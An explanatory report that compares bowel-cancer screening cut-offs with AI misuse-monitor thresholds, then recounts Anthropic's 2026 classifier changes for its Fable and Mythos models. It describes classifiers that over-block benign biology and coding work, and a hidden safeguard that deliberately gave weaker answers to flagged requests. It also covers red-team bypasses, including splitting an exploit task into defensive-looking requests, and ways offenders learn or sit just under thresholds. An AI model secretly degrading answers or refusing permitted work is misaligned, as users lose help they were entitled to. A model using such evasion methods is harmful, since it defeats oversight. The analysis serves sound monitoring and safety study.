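The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures haemoglobin, a blood protein, in a stool sample collected at home. Bowel tumours often bleed, so a higher reading means a greater chance of cancer. The laboratory reports the reading in micrograms per gram of faeces (µg/g), and the programme offers a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to anyone at or above the cut-off. Doctors look for cancers and also for advanced adenomas, which they remove because these growths are large or abnormal enough to be likely to turn into cancer. People below the cut-off usually receive another test two years later.

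The blood reading corresponds to a monitor's score, a positive test to a flag, and a colonoscopy to human review. According to the New Zealand Government's *Home test will unlock lower bowel screening age* (2026), colonoscopies are the hardest part of the system to expand, because each one needs a trained specialist, theatre time and equipment.

The same test can have different cut-offs for different groups. In July 2026, New Zealand began to offer its screening test to people with bowel symptoms, with a lower cut-off than it uses for screening. In Scotland, the screening guidelines use 80 µg/g, while doctors assessing people with symptoms often use 10 µg/g. The expected-cost criterion supports a lower cut-off for people with symptoms, because cancer is far more common among them. One Edinburgh hospital reported cancer in 6.6% of its more urgent referrals, whereas Dutch screening found it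 in about 0.6% of the people tested in the first months.

New Zealand also wanted to free up colonoscopies. Many patients with symptoms had previously gone straight onto the colonoscopy waiting list. The New Zealand Government's *Bowel screening age drops to 56 from today* (2026) forecasts that the test will cut these referrals by up to 30%, which would help the country offer screening to younger people. A company whose reviewers serve two monitors could similarly move reviews from the queue where they find less to the other queue.

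### Choosing by score or letting the queue overflow

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals could not offer a colonoscopy to everyone who tested positive. Aznar-Gimeno, Carrera-Lasfuentes and colleagues (2021) compared two responses in *Evidence-Based Selection on the Appropriate FIT Cut-Off Point in CRC Screening Programs*, using records from the Spanish region of Aragón. Between 2014 and 2018, the region had invited 146,811 people aged 60 to 70 and tested 76,452 of them with a cut-off of 20 µg/g. This cut-off required 6,606 colonoscopies for every 100,000 people invited.

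The researchers then supposed that only 60% to 90% of those colonoscopies were available. The region could keep the cut-off and choose at random who had a colonoscopy that year, or keep it and put men first, because men have more serious growths. It could also raise the cut-off until the number of positive tests matched the number of colonoscopies. The table gives the cancers left undiagnosed each year per 100,000 people invited:

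| Colonoscopies available | Same cut-off, random choice | Same cut-off, men first | Higher cut-off | Cut-off needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34 | 22 | 9 | 25 µg/g |
| 80% | 67 | 44 | 21 | 32 µg/g |
| 70% | 101 | 65 | 29 | 40 µg/g |
| 60% | 135 | 87 | 36 | 51 µg/g |

Leaving out the 40% of people who test positive with the lowest readings misses only about 11% of the cancers in that group, because most people with cancer have higher readings. Leaving out 40% at random misses 40% of the cancers. Both methods miss about 40% of small, low-risk adenomas, which bleed little and so barely affect the reading.

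The ROC curve shows why this happens. If reviewers examine a random half of a monitor's flags, they halve both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so the operating point moves along a straight line towards the bottom left corner. Raising the threshold keeps the point on the curve, which lies above that line whenever higher scores reliably mean more danger.

The example company can review 500 actions a day. If it keeps the middle setting, it gets 1,008 flags a day, and reviewers who pick 500 of them at random will see about 4 of the 8 dangerous actions. More than 3,500 flags will also be unread by the end of a week. If the company instead reviews every flag from the strict setting and uses its remaining reviews on the actions that scored just below it, reviewers will see at least 7.4 dangerous actions a day.

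These Spanish figures are projections from real test results, and nobody ran the two policies side by side. The two cut-offs also affect the people who miss out differently. With the old cut-off, they have a positive result and join the next year's candidates, so the programme diagnoses many of them late. With the higher cut-off, they receive a negative result and wait for the next round or for symptoms. Aznar-Gimeno and colleagues did not model how far the growths would progress in either case, and acknowledged that a higher cut-off would do more harm the longer it stayed in place.

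A service can avoid giving people a false all-clear by keeping everyone on the list and seeing those with the highest scores first. English hospitals did this for people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. These patients normally have regular colonoscopies whatever their symptoms. *Risk-stratified faecal immunochemical testing (FIT) for urgent colonoscopy in Lynch syndrome* (Lincoln, Benton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 60 patients at or above the cut-off of 10 µg/g waited a median of 49 days, compared with 122 days for all participants. Doctors found seven cancers, three of them in people below the cut-off. Seven is too few to give a reliable detection rate, but examining only the patients at or above the cut-off would have missed those three. An AI company can easily do the same by storing its lower-scoring flags and reviewing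 them when staff have time, as long as those flags don't need an immediate response.

### The Dutch change of 2014

The Dutch colorectal cancer screening programme started in January 2014 with a cut-off of 15 µg/g. Planners expected 60% of invitees to take part and 6.4% of tests to be positive. *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) reports that participation reached 71% and that 10.6% of tests in the first half of the year were positive after adjustment for age. Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar (2014), in *CRC screening in the Netherlands; issues to consider*, estimated that the programme needed 64,000 colonoscopies a year instead of 28,000. Waiting times grew, and the programme temporarily invited fewer people.

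Score drift was part of the problem. The pilot studies had used another brand of test, and Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues suspect that manufacturers had since changed the fluid that preserves the sample, so that a reading of 15 µg/g no longer meant the same thing as in the pilots.

In July 2014, the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, raised the cut-off to 47 µg/g. These are the planned results and the observed ones, with the observed figures adjusted for age:

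| | Planned | Observed at 15 µg/g | Observed at 47 µg/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Precision, for cancer or advanced adenoma | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 people tested | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 people tested | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |
| False positives, as a share of everyone tested | not given | 5.0% | 2.6% |

The higher cut-off reduced demand for colonoscopies by 37% and false positives by 48%, but the programme found 23% fewer cancers per person tested. The programme tested different people in the two halves of the year, however, and they may have differed in more than age.

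Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues used stored readings from everyone tested at the 15 µg/g cut-off to work out who would still have been positive at 47 µg/g. The higher cut-off would have produced 6,433 fewer positive tests (a fall of 41%). It would also have missed 132 of the 911 cancers the programme found (14.5%) and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas (31%). This comparison isolates the effect of changing the cut-off because the people, readings and diagnoses are the same in both cases. It suggests that the 23% fall in cancers overstates that effect.

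By the same calculation, about 49 fewer people would have tested positive for each cancer missed between the two cut-offs. The published percentages imply that about 29% of the colonoscopies in that range found a cancer or an advanced adenoma, compared with 50% of those above it. The lower yield made that range the right place to cut colonoscopies, but the yield was still substantial.

Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues anticipated the objection that it is unethical to raise a cut-off after screening has begun, since a country should not start screening until it can examine everyone who tests positive. They replied that capacity was not the only reason, because the new cut-off also restored the balance of benefits and harms that the Dutch Health Council had recommended. The results at 47 µg/g in the table are close to the plan, which largely supports their reply. However, Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar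 estimated that the unexpectedly high participation and positivity would prevent about 300 more deaths a year than planned. Raising the cut-off gave up some of that benefit, and a country with spare colonoscopy capacity might reasonably have kept the old cut-off.

### Cancers that the higher cut-off missed

People who test negative don't have colonoscopies, so a screening programme has the same verification bias as an AI monitor. Its great advantage is that many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years and enter a national registry. Toes-Zoutendijk, Kooyker and colleagues matched about 485,000 negative results from 2014 with the Dutch registry in *Incidence of Interval Colorectal Cancer After Negative Results* (2020). They found 544 cancers diagnosed before the next test was due, or within two years for people too old for another test.

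After adjustment for age, there were 9.5 missed cancers per 10,000 negative results at a cut-off of 15 µg/g and 13.8 at 47 µg/g. The estimated detection rate for cancer fell from 90.5% to 82.9%. The unadjusted rates of missed cancer were almost identical, at 11.3 and 11.2 per 10,000, because the people tested at the lower cut-off were on average five years older and so more likely to develop cancer. Comparing only the unadjusted rates would hide the harm done by tripling the cut-off.

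Both detection rates are probably too high, because a cancer that the test missed may take more than two years to cause symptoms, and some people die of other causes first. However, some of the 544 cancers may still have been adenomas when the person took the test, which would make the rates too low. In studies that gave everyone a colonoscopy after one test, the detection rate was about 71%.

Still higher cut-offs would have reduced the detection rate much more. When the researchers applied other cut-offs to the stored readings, the rate fell below 70% above 90 µg/g and to 52% at 160 µg/g. The modest loss between 15 and 47 µg/g therefore does not predict the effect of another threefold increase.

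Screening two years later found some of the growths that the higher cut-off had missed. Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, followed people into their next test, when everyone had the 47 µg/g cut-off. In the first round, the lower cut-off had found 11.8 more cancers and advanced adenomas per 1,000 people than the higher one. Over both rounds together, the difference was 7.0 per 1,000, about 40% smaller. For cancers alone, the two-round totals did not differ significantly between the groups.

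This recovery depended on people coming back, and 93.5% of those invited again did. The programme did not reinvite its oldest participants, so it could not later find what it had missed in them. Kooyker and colleagues also lacked data on how advanced the cancers were by the second round. A cancer found two years late still counts as found, but it may be harder to treat.

The second round of screening found a cancer or advanced adenoma in 12% of the people who had passed the first round with a score just below the cut-off (15 to 47 µg/g), compared with 0.6% of those who had no detectable blood in the first round. Kooyker and colleagues suggest testing people sooner if they narrowly pass. An AI company could likewise keep the scores of accounts that narrowly pass and review those accounts again before the others.

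### Other ways to save colonoscopies

Before RIVM raised the cut-off, modellers compared raising it with postponing screening for particular age groups. Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar reported that, for every 1,000 colonoscopies saved, the programme would fail to prevent 15 cancer deaths if the cut-off rose to 47 µg/g. It would fail to prevent 17 to 19 if screening was postponed for people aged 63, 65 or 67, and 45 to 48 if it was postponed for those aged 75 or 76.

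The average was 15 additional deaths per 1,000 colonoscopies avoided, but this ratio rose with the cut-off. A smaller increase, to about 26 µg/g, would have led to 12 deaths per 1,000. The final step, from about 34 to 47 µg/g, avoided another 7,900 colonoscopies and led to about 150 more deaths, or 19 per 1,000, roughly the same ratio as postponing screening for a younger age group. The published figures are too rounded to rank these options exactly, but a smaller increase combined with one postponement might have done about as well.

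de Jonge, van de Schootbrugge-Vandermeer and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling optimal use of temporarily restricted colonoscopy capacity*, returned to the question during the pandemic. They used MISCAN-Colon, a computer model that simulates the lives of millions of people as growths appear, progress and respond to screening. In the model, the Netherlands adopted one of several measures for 18 months from July 2020 and then returned to normal. Without any measure, it would have needed about 148,000 colonoscopies. The table compares some of the measures, with harms counted up to 2050:

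| Temporary measure | Colonoscopies saved | Extra cancers | Extra cancer deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 50 µg/g | 11,700 (7.3%) | 400 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Cut-off of 55 µg/g | 15,000 (10.2%) | 600 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Cut-off of 60 µg/g | 18,700 (12.7%) | 700 | 300 | 3,200 |
| Cut-off of 70 µg/g | 25,100 (17.0%) | 900 | 400 | 4,400 |
| Skip people aged 55 | 9,200 (6.2%) | 200 | 100 | 2,700 |
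| Skip people aged 63 and 65 | 16,100 (10.9%) | 600 | 400 | 5,200 |
| Test every 30 months | 19,000 (12.9%) | 200 fewer | 300 fewer | 900 |
| Test every 36 months | 16,200 (11.0%) | 400 | 100 fewer | 5,300 |

The article gives different figures in its text and its table for the harm from a higher cut-off. The text gives 400 to 900 extra deaths, while the table gives 400 to 900 extra cancers and 200 to 400 extra deaths. The table is almost certainly right, because the text gives 900 deaths as 0.18% of the total, but 900 is 0.5% of the 173,800 deaths the model predicts without any measure. The first row also has a smaller error, giving 11,700 as 7.3% of 148,000 when it is 7.9%.

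Raising the cut-off again lost 0.15 to 0.18 life-years for each colonoscopy saved, compared with about 0.3 for skipping age groups. Testing everyone slightly less often lost even fewer. Raising the cut-off to 60 µg/g and lengthening the interval to 30 months each saved almost the same number of colonoscopies, but the higher cut-off lost more than three times as many life-years.

In the model, the longer interval reduces cancer deaths because people have their tests at slightly older ages, when the risk is higher and the tests find more cancer. Someone who would have had tests at 71, 73 and 75 instead has them at 71.5, 73.5 and 75.5. This advantage disappears if the programme keeps its upper age limit and people lose their last test. In that case, the model predicts up to 2,200 extra deaths and 18,100 lost life-years. Longer intervals also push some demand into later years, so they suit a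 temporary shortage better than a permanent one.

A programme can also change the testing interval and the cut-off together. *Colorectal Cancer Screening within Colonoscopy Capacity Constraints* modelled 525 combinations for Ireland, assuming everyone takes every test. Testing people aged 60 to 72 every four years with a cut-off of 10 µg/g required 6% fewer colonoscopies and prevented 15% more cancer deaths than a strategy with a cut-off of 40 µg/g. A high cut-off may therefore be a poor use of scarce specialists if the programme could test less often instead.

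### A second test in Edinburgh

The Western General Hospital in Edinburgh could not offer a colonoscopy to everyone with worrying symptoms during the pandemic. It used the stool test to set priorities, but added a second stool test and a simplified CT scan to find cancers that the first test had missed. Maeda, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of missing colorectal cancer with a COVID-adapted diagnostic pathway*, modelled the results with a cut-off of 10 µg/g. A positive result on any test led to a colonoscopy or an equivalent scan, which the last column counts together:

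| Pathway | Share of cancers missed | Cancers missed per 1,000 patients | Colonoscopies per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy for everyone | 5.0% | 3.3 | 1,000 |
| One stool test | 20.2% | 13.3 | 287 |
| Two stool tests | 15.5% | 10.2 | 358 |
| One stool test and a CT scan | 7.2% | 4.7 | 356 |
| Two stool tests and a CT scan | 6.5% | 4.3 | 418 |

Adding a CT scan leads to almost the same number of colonoscopies as adding a second stool test, but prevents nearly three times as many missed cancers. A tumour that doesn't bleed may go undetected however many stool tests are done, but still show up on a scan. If patients already get the scan, adding a second stool test leads to 62 more colonoscopies per 1,000 patients and finds fewer than 0.5 additional cancers.

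The hospital had in effect built a better monitor, with a new ROC curve. Moving the cut-off alone can achieve very little when the score carries too little information. In the Lynch syndrome study, lowering the cut-off from 10 to 6 µg/g would have added 21 positive patients. Doctors found no cancer or advanced adenoma in the 18 who had colonoscopy results, and the other three had no results yet.

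These Edinburgh figures are modelled, and some of the inputs are guesses. The hospital had found no cancers among patients whose second stool test was positive after a negative first one, so the researchers had to assume a benefit from repeating the test. They also assumed that normal CT scans had missed nothing, because patients with normal scans had no colonoscopy to check the result. If the scan finds only half of all cancers, one stool test plus a scan would miss 8.3 cancers per 1,000 patients, which is much worse than 4.7 but still better than two stool tests.

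When some equipment became available again in June 2020, the hospital chose each patient's examination based on their readings. Patients above 80 µg/g had a colonoscopy, those between 10 and 79 µg/g had a detailed CT scan of the bowel, and those with two readings below 10 µg/g had the simplified scan. An AI company could reserve halts and human reviews for the highest scores and send intermediate scores to a second monitor, preferably one that uses different evidence.

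### Where tumours and AI misuse differ

The argument for choosing by score applies to any monitor whose higher scores mean more danger and whose reviewers can't examine every flag, but the Dutch rates do not. About half of the Dutch colonoscopies at 47 µg/g found something serious, while only 6.5% of the example company's flags are real even at its strict setting. The Dutch programme avoided 49 referrals for each cancer it missed, while the company avoids 900 false alarms for each catch it loses by moving from its middle setting to its strict one.

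Tumours also don't adapt to a new cut-off, but people who misuse an AI system may, which weakens the case for reviewing AI flags strictly in order of score. After reviewing its 107 strict flags, the company has 393 reviews left for the 901 flags between the middle and strict thresholds. If it always reviews the highest scores first, an offender who learns to stay near the bottom of that band is never caught. If it chooses at random within the band, each attempt has a 44% chance of review, and an offender who tries four times has about a 90% chance of being reviewed at least once. Random choice catches somewhat less when nobody is adapting, so the company has to judge how much its offenders can learn.

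Cancer screening also allows more time to catch a miss. Adenomas usually take years to become cancers, so a second round can make up for some of the first round's misses, and testing every 30 months does little harm. An agent that sends a password to an attacker does the damage at once, and checking its next action more carefully won't undo it. The comparison is closer for dangers that persist, such as a hidden flaw in a company's code or an account that someone misuses for months, because a later check may still find them in time.

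A missed tumour harms one patient, so the number of missed cancers is a reasonable first measure of harm. When an AI monitor misses actions, one could harm thousands of people while a hundred others harm nobody. Rationing follow-up by score therefore works well only if the score reflects how serious a danger is as well as how likely it is. The stool test's score does this to some extent, since cancers tend to bleed more than small adenomas, and in the Spanish projections a higher cut-off missed a much smaller share of cancers than of low-risk growths. But a monitor could easily score a crude attempt at petty fraud higher than a carefully worded request for help with a pathogen, and raising the threshold would then discard the more dangerous case first.

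Errors in cancer screening and AI monitoring also affect different people. Someone who has an unnecessary colonoscopy took the screening test for their own health, and it might have saved their life. When a monitor interrupts a user's legitimate work, that user usually gains little directly from the monitoring, and a missed attack may harm people who have never used the system.

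## Anthropic's changes to its misuse classifiers in 2026

Between June and October 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made six changes to what its most capable models would answer and for whom. It had much less evidence to guide them because AI monitoring has no equivalent of the Dutch cancer registry, which recorded what screening had missed.

Anthropic's misuse classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers in a successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. The classifiers that Anthropic launched in June 2026 followed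 the same design but had a much broader scope and interrupted far more people.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind of change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 launches with a large safety margin and most biology requests blocked | Lower threshold, and a wider category in biology | Capability, and a wish to release quickly |
| 10–11 June | A hidden safeguard becomes visible | New response to a flag | Users' objections |
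| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a classifier aimed at one reported bypass | Retrained classifier | Government order |
| 7 August | Fewer biology requests blocked | Redefined category and retrained classifier | Cost to users, better discrimination |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code | Redefined category and retrained classifier, still with a wide margin | Benefit to defenders; capability, for the margin |
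| October | Three levels of access for verified security professionals | Separate operating points | Access for defenders |

The third column is partly inference. Anthropic described its boundaries in words and diagrams, without giving score thresholds.

### A wide safety margin at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of vetted organisations. At launch, Anthropic said the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could give attackers real help, so classifiers would pass requests in those fields to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

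The cybersecurity monitor works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation, based partly on the probe's result. The second stage, which needs more compute, therefore runs on only part of the traffic, but dangerous requests that the probe misses never reach it. If each stage caught 95% of the dangerous requests that reached it, the two together would catch about 90%.

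According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This safety margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Someone who fools a classifier slightly may get only an answer inside the margin, and would have to fool it much more thoroughly to get anything dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any previous launch. In this report's terms, enlarging the margin is most like lowering the threshold, although a developer can also create a margin by training the classifier to block borderline examples.

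Anthropic also changed the target of its biology classifiers, which had previously blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer confident that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the model had become much better at real scientific tasks. Fable 5 therefore handed over most requests about biology and chemistry. The company said it had prioritized an early release over precise safeguards.

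The classifiers reportedly triggered a switch to Opus in fewer than 5% of sessions, on average. Those switches could be spread very unevenly across users. If 4% of sessions belonged to biologists who were always switched and the other 96% had a 1% chance of a switch, the overall rate would still be just under 5%. The figure also doesn't separate correct switches from false alarms. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught all of them, only 0.2% of switches would be justified at a 5% switching rate.

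A switch is also worse for some users than for others. In Anthropic's apps, the user receives an answer from Opus and a notice. In the main interface for developers, the default is a refusal with a reason, and developers have to arrange the fallback themselves. The launch system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.49% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the Claude app. The test counts requests the model declined, and presumably not those that Opus answered instead, so this figure is probably not comparable with the earlier 5%. The refusal rate, which the 2025 and early 2026 papers used to measure the burden on users, therefore misses much of the burden from Fable 5's classifiers.

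Complaints began at once, as Anthropic had expected. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the classifiers might block some benign requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The blogger thezvi defended Anthropic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that without broad safeguards there would have been no public Fable, so users would in practice have been using Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good argument for the release but a weaker one for the particular threshold, because Anthropic could have chosen a somewhat smaller margin and accepted more misses. The argument is also weak for biologists, whose requests mostly went to Opus anyway.

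### From hidden to visible safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with a classifier for requests about building frontier AI models, such as the infrastructure for training them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not take similar precautions. The safeguard did not notify users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still responded to flagged requests, but with deliberately less useful answers. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

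AI researchers found the passage describing the safeguard in the system card and objected within hours. Some of the critics usually sided with Anthropic on safety. By the next day the company had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A visible safeguard can produce more false alarms because it gives offenders feedback. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly. Someone who sees every flag can reword a request until it passes, and so learn roughly where the threshold is. Anthropic then has to set the threshold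 with a margin, so that requests that narrowly avoid a flag are still harmless. If the safeguard is hidden, an offender who gets a weak answer can't easily tell whether the classifier flagged the request or the model did poorly.

Anthropic accounted for this feedback in its red-team tests, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. One automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back to an earlier point whenever the classifier blocked it. It completed 5% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 under that model's usual safeguards. Human testers in a public competition couldn't go back after a block, which Anthropic listed among its reasons for caution about their low success rate.

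Hiding the flags also hides the false alarms, which is a serious drawback. A user who doesn't know about a flag can't appeal, rephrase or choose another model, and the company loses the complaints that would have revealed its mistakes. Only Anthropic could check its claim that the hidden safeguard had very few false positives. The 0.03% estimate also understates the burden, because once people know that a model sometimes secretly weakens its answers, anyone in the field who gets a poor answer has reason to wonder whether it was weakened.

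The June decision changed what happened after the classifier flagged something, and any change to the classifier itself followed from that. An operator who makes the response to flags visible may therefore need a new threshold, even if the traffic and the monitor stay the same.

### The export-control order and the July return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

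The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the demonstration code. It concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. This is Anthropic's own account of a failure in its product, and the order suggests that officials initially took the report more seriously.

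The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a newly trained classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that officials had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say by how much.

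The 99% figure is a detection rate for one known technique, so it gives little assurance that a new technique would be detected. According to Anthropic, most of what the new classifier caught was close to harmless. Judged only by the misuse it prevented, the change achieved very little for the extra false alarms it caused.

The suspension changed the calculation. For 19 days, every session that would have used Fable 5 had to use a weaker model or a competitor's. At a fallback rate of 5%, moving as many sessions would take about 380 days. If another embarrassing bypass might lead to another suspension, a company could reasonably accept many extra interruptions to prevent such a bypass, even if it would do no harm itself. Outside pressure can therefore make a miss worse for the company even when the missed request is no more dangerous. Whether governments should have this influence over thresholds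 is a separate question.

Shortly after the return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which they should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which professionals do every day but which Fable 5 should also block.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Many of these should pass, but the safety margin catches a large fraction.
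- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and secure coding, which the classifiers should allow, although the margin may catch some.

This definition depends partly on other companies' models. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if widely available models can easily find it, and high-risk otherwise. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests therefore move from the high-risk group to the low-risk one, even if neither Fable 5 nor its classifier has changed. Detection rates for high-risk requests in July and December may cover different sets of requests.

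Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity has the same moving baseline. It rates a jailbreak partly by how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, and a jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating regardless of its other features. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique that led to the suspension would probably have received that rating.

### The August biology update

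On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier through the new rules and retraining described earlier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules, which describe harmless uses in much more detail. The change helped users with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

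Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The broad classifier had frustrated legitimate users, and the new one was better at distinguishing ordinary questions from research that could contribute to a weapon. The second reason matters more for safety. As evidence for it, Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives no number, so "generally" could mean 99% or 85%.

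Sources also differ on what the 85% figure covers. Anthropic's August announcement applied it to biology-related fallbacks across its products. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, tbreak, a technology site, reported the same percentage for benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Those questions are much easier to recognize as harmless, so a classifier could stop flagging most of them while interrupting working biologists as often as before.

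### New rules for finding vulnerabilities in September

Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as Anthropic's most capable public model on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and described this as a response to a major complaint from developers. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

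The largest identifiable change was to the rules about what the classifiers block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as they already could with Opus 5. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program, so the kind of file is rough evidence of who is asking. The classifiers will still block some legitimate researchers who don't have access to the source code.

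Anthropic also retrained the classifiers to allow more defensive work, such as repairing known flaws and responding to incidents. But it kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, and it expected Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than Opus 5's. The 60% reduction combines all these changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

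The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. According to tbreak, Anthropic was comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 in sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool. If the comparison used Fable 5 as it was after July, part of the improvement only reversed the July increase. For example, if there were 100 interventions at launch and 200 after the July change, a 60% cut would leave 80, only a fifth below the launch level. According to the system card, however, Anthropic expected significantly fewer false positives than at launch, so the improvement was probably more than a reversal.

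By September, Anthropic's policy permitted some behavior that had looked like a failure in June. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to get Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities in 24 test files and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic counted none of this as a breach, because its policy now permitted it and no working exploit resulted. The outputs resemble those in the Amazon report, though they may not have been equally detailed. Counts of successful bypasses in June and September would therefore use different definitions.

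Anthropic published more about detection in September than in August. Its classifiers flagged every example in a test set of harmful cybersecurity requests, and Fable 5.1 resisted the automated attacker that can rewind about as well as Fable 5 did. Another company, Trajectory Labs, worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without producing a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. These results are evidence that the September changes did not open a large gap.

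They still don't rule out smaller ones, since a test with no misses only puts an upper limit on the miss rate, and that limit depends on the size of the test. For another test, of requests to find vulnerabilities, Anthropic took examples from traffic that its own probes had flagged and had a language model grade them. That sample is convenient for measuring false alarms, but it has verification bias, because it excludes any disguised requests that the probes missed.

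Trajectory Labs also obtained working exploits in four sessions by combining material from Fable 5.1 with work by a weaker model. The testers split each task into requests that looked defensive or educational, all of which the policy allowed. The four sessions would therefore count as misses only if the detection rate were measured on whole projects rather than single requests. Even then, they would not count if the weaker model could have done as well by itself, as Anthropic expects it could.

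Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to MacRumors (2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the same general arrangement, in which the system sends many flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to less capable models. This description does not show whether Anthropic kept the same classifiers or introduced new ones with a different threshold.

### Different thresholds for verified users

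A single public threshold applies to both security professionals and people pretending to be security professionals. Anthropic's verification programmes separate the two groups. The cybersecurity programme had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Each offers capable models with classifiers that block less. A similar programme gives life scientists models with more permissive biology safeguards.

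Decision theory supports this arrangement if vetting lowers the base rate. Suppose that attackers send one in 1,000 of the public's requests to write an exploit but only one in 100,000 of those from vetted firms, and that a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the classifier should allow a request from the public only if its score is at least ten times as common among harmless requests as among dangerous ones, but should block a request from a vetted firm only if its score is at least ten times as common among dangerous requests as among harmless ones. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100 in likelihood ratio, although the classifier and the relative harm of the two errors are the same.

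Moving professionals into their own group also raises the share of malicious requests in the group they leave. If 900 of the 999 legitimate requests in that public example moved to the verified programme, the attacker's request would be one of the remaining 100. The public base rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which would justify an even stricter public threshold. That threshold would interrupt legitimate users who can't get verified more often.

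Independent researchers can apply only for Defense access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and about places where a government might force a user to share access. For Specialized access, it reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. These rules may well lower the base rate of misuse, but they rely partly on applicants proving their identity, which may be hard for an honest researcher without an institution.

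The low base rate also lasts only while verified people are the only ones using the accounts. An attacker who steals a verified login gets both a capable model and a permissive threshold. The programme therefore has stricter security requirements at higher levels, and from 15 December even Defense users must have phishing-resistant login protection. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain data for monitoring, and it can narrow or withdraw access. These measures make it less likely that an attacker gets in and limit the harm they can do before being noticed. Without them, the greater harm from a miss could cancel the benefit of the lower base rate.

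Verification doesn't remove every error at the boundary. In July, Anthropic listed reverse engineering of malware as a benign use that its classifiers should allow. On its October help page, Anthropic warned that the public models might still interrupt malware analysis and advised blocked professionals to apply for verification. An application takes up to about seven business days, so the programme suits people who do security work regularly better than someone with one urgent problem.

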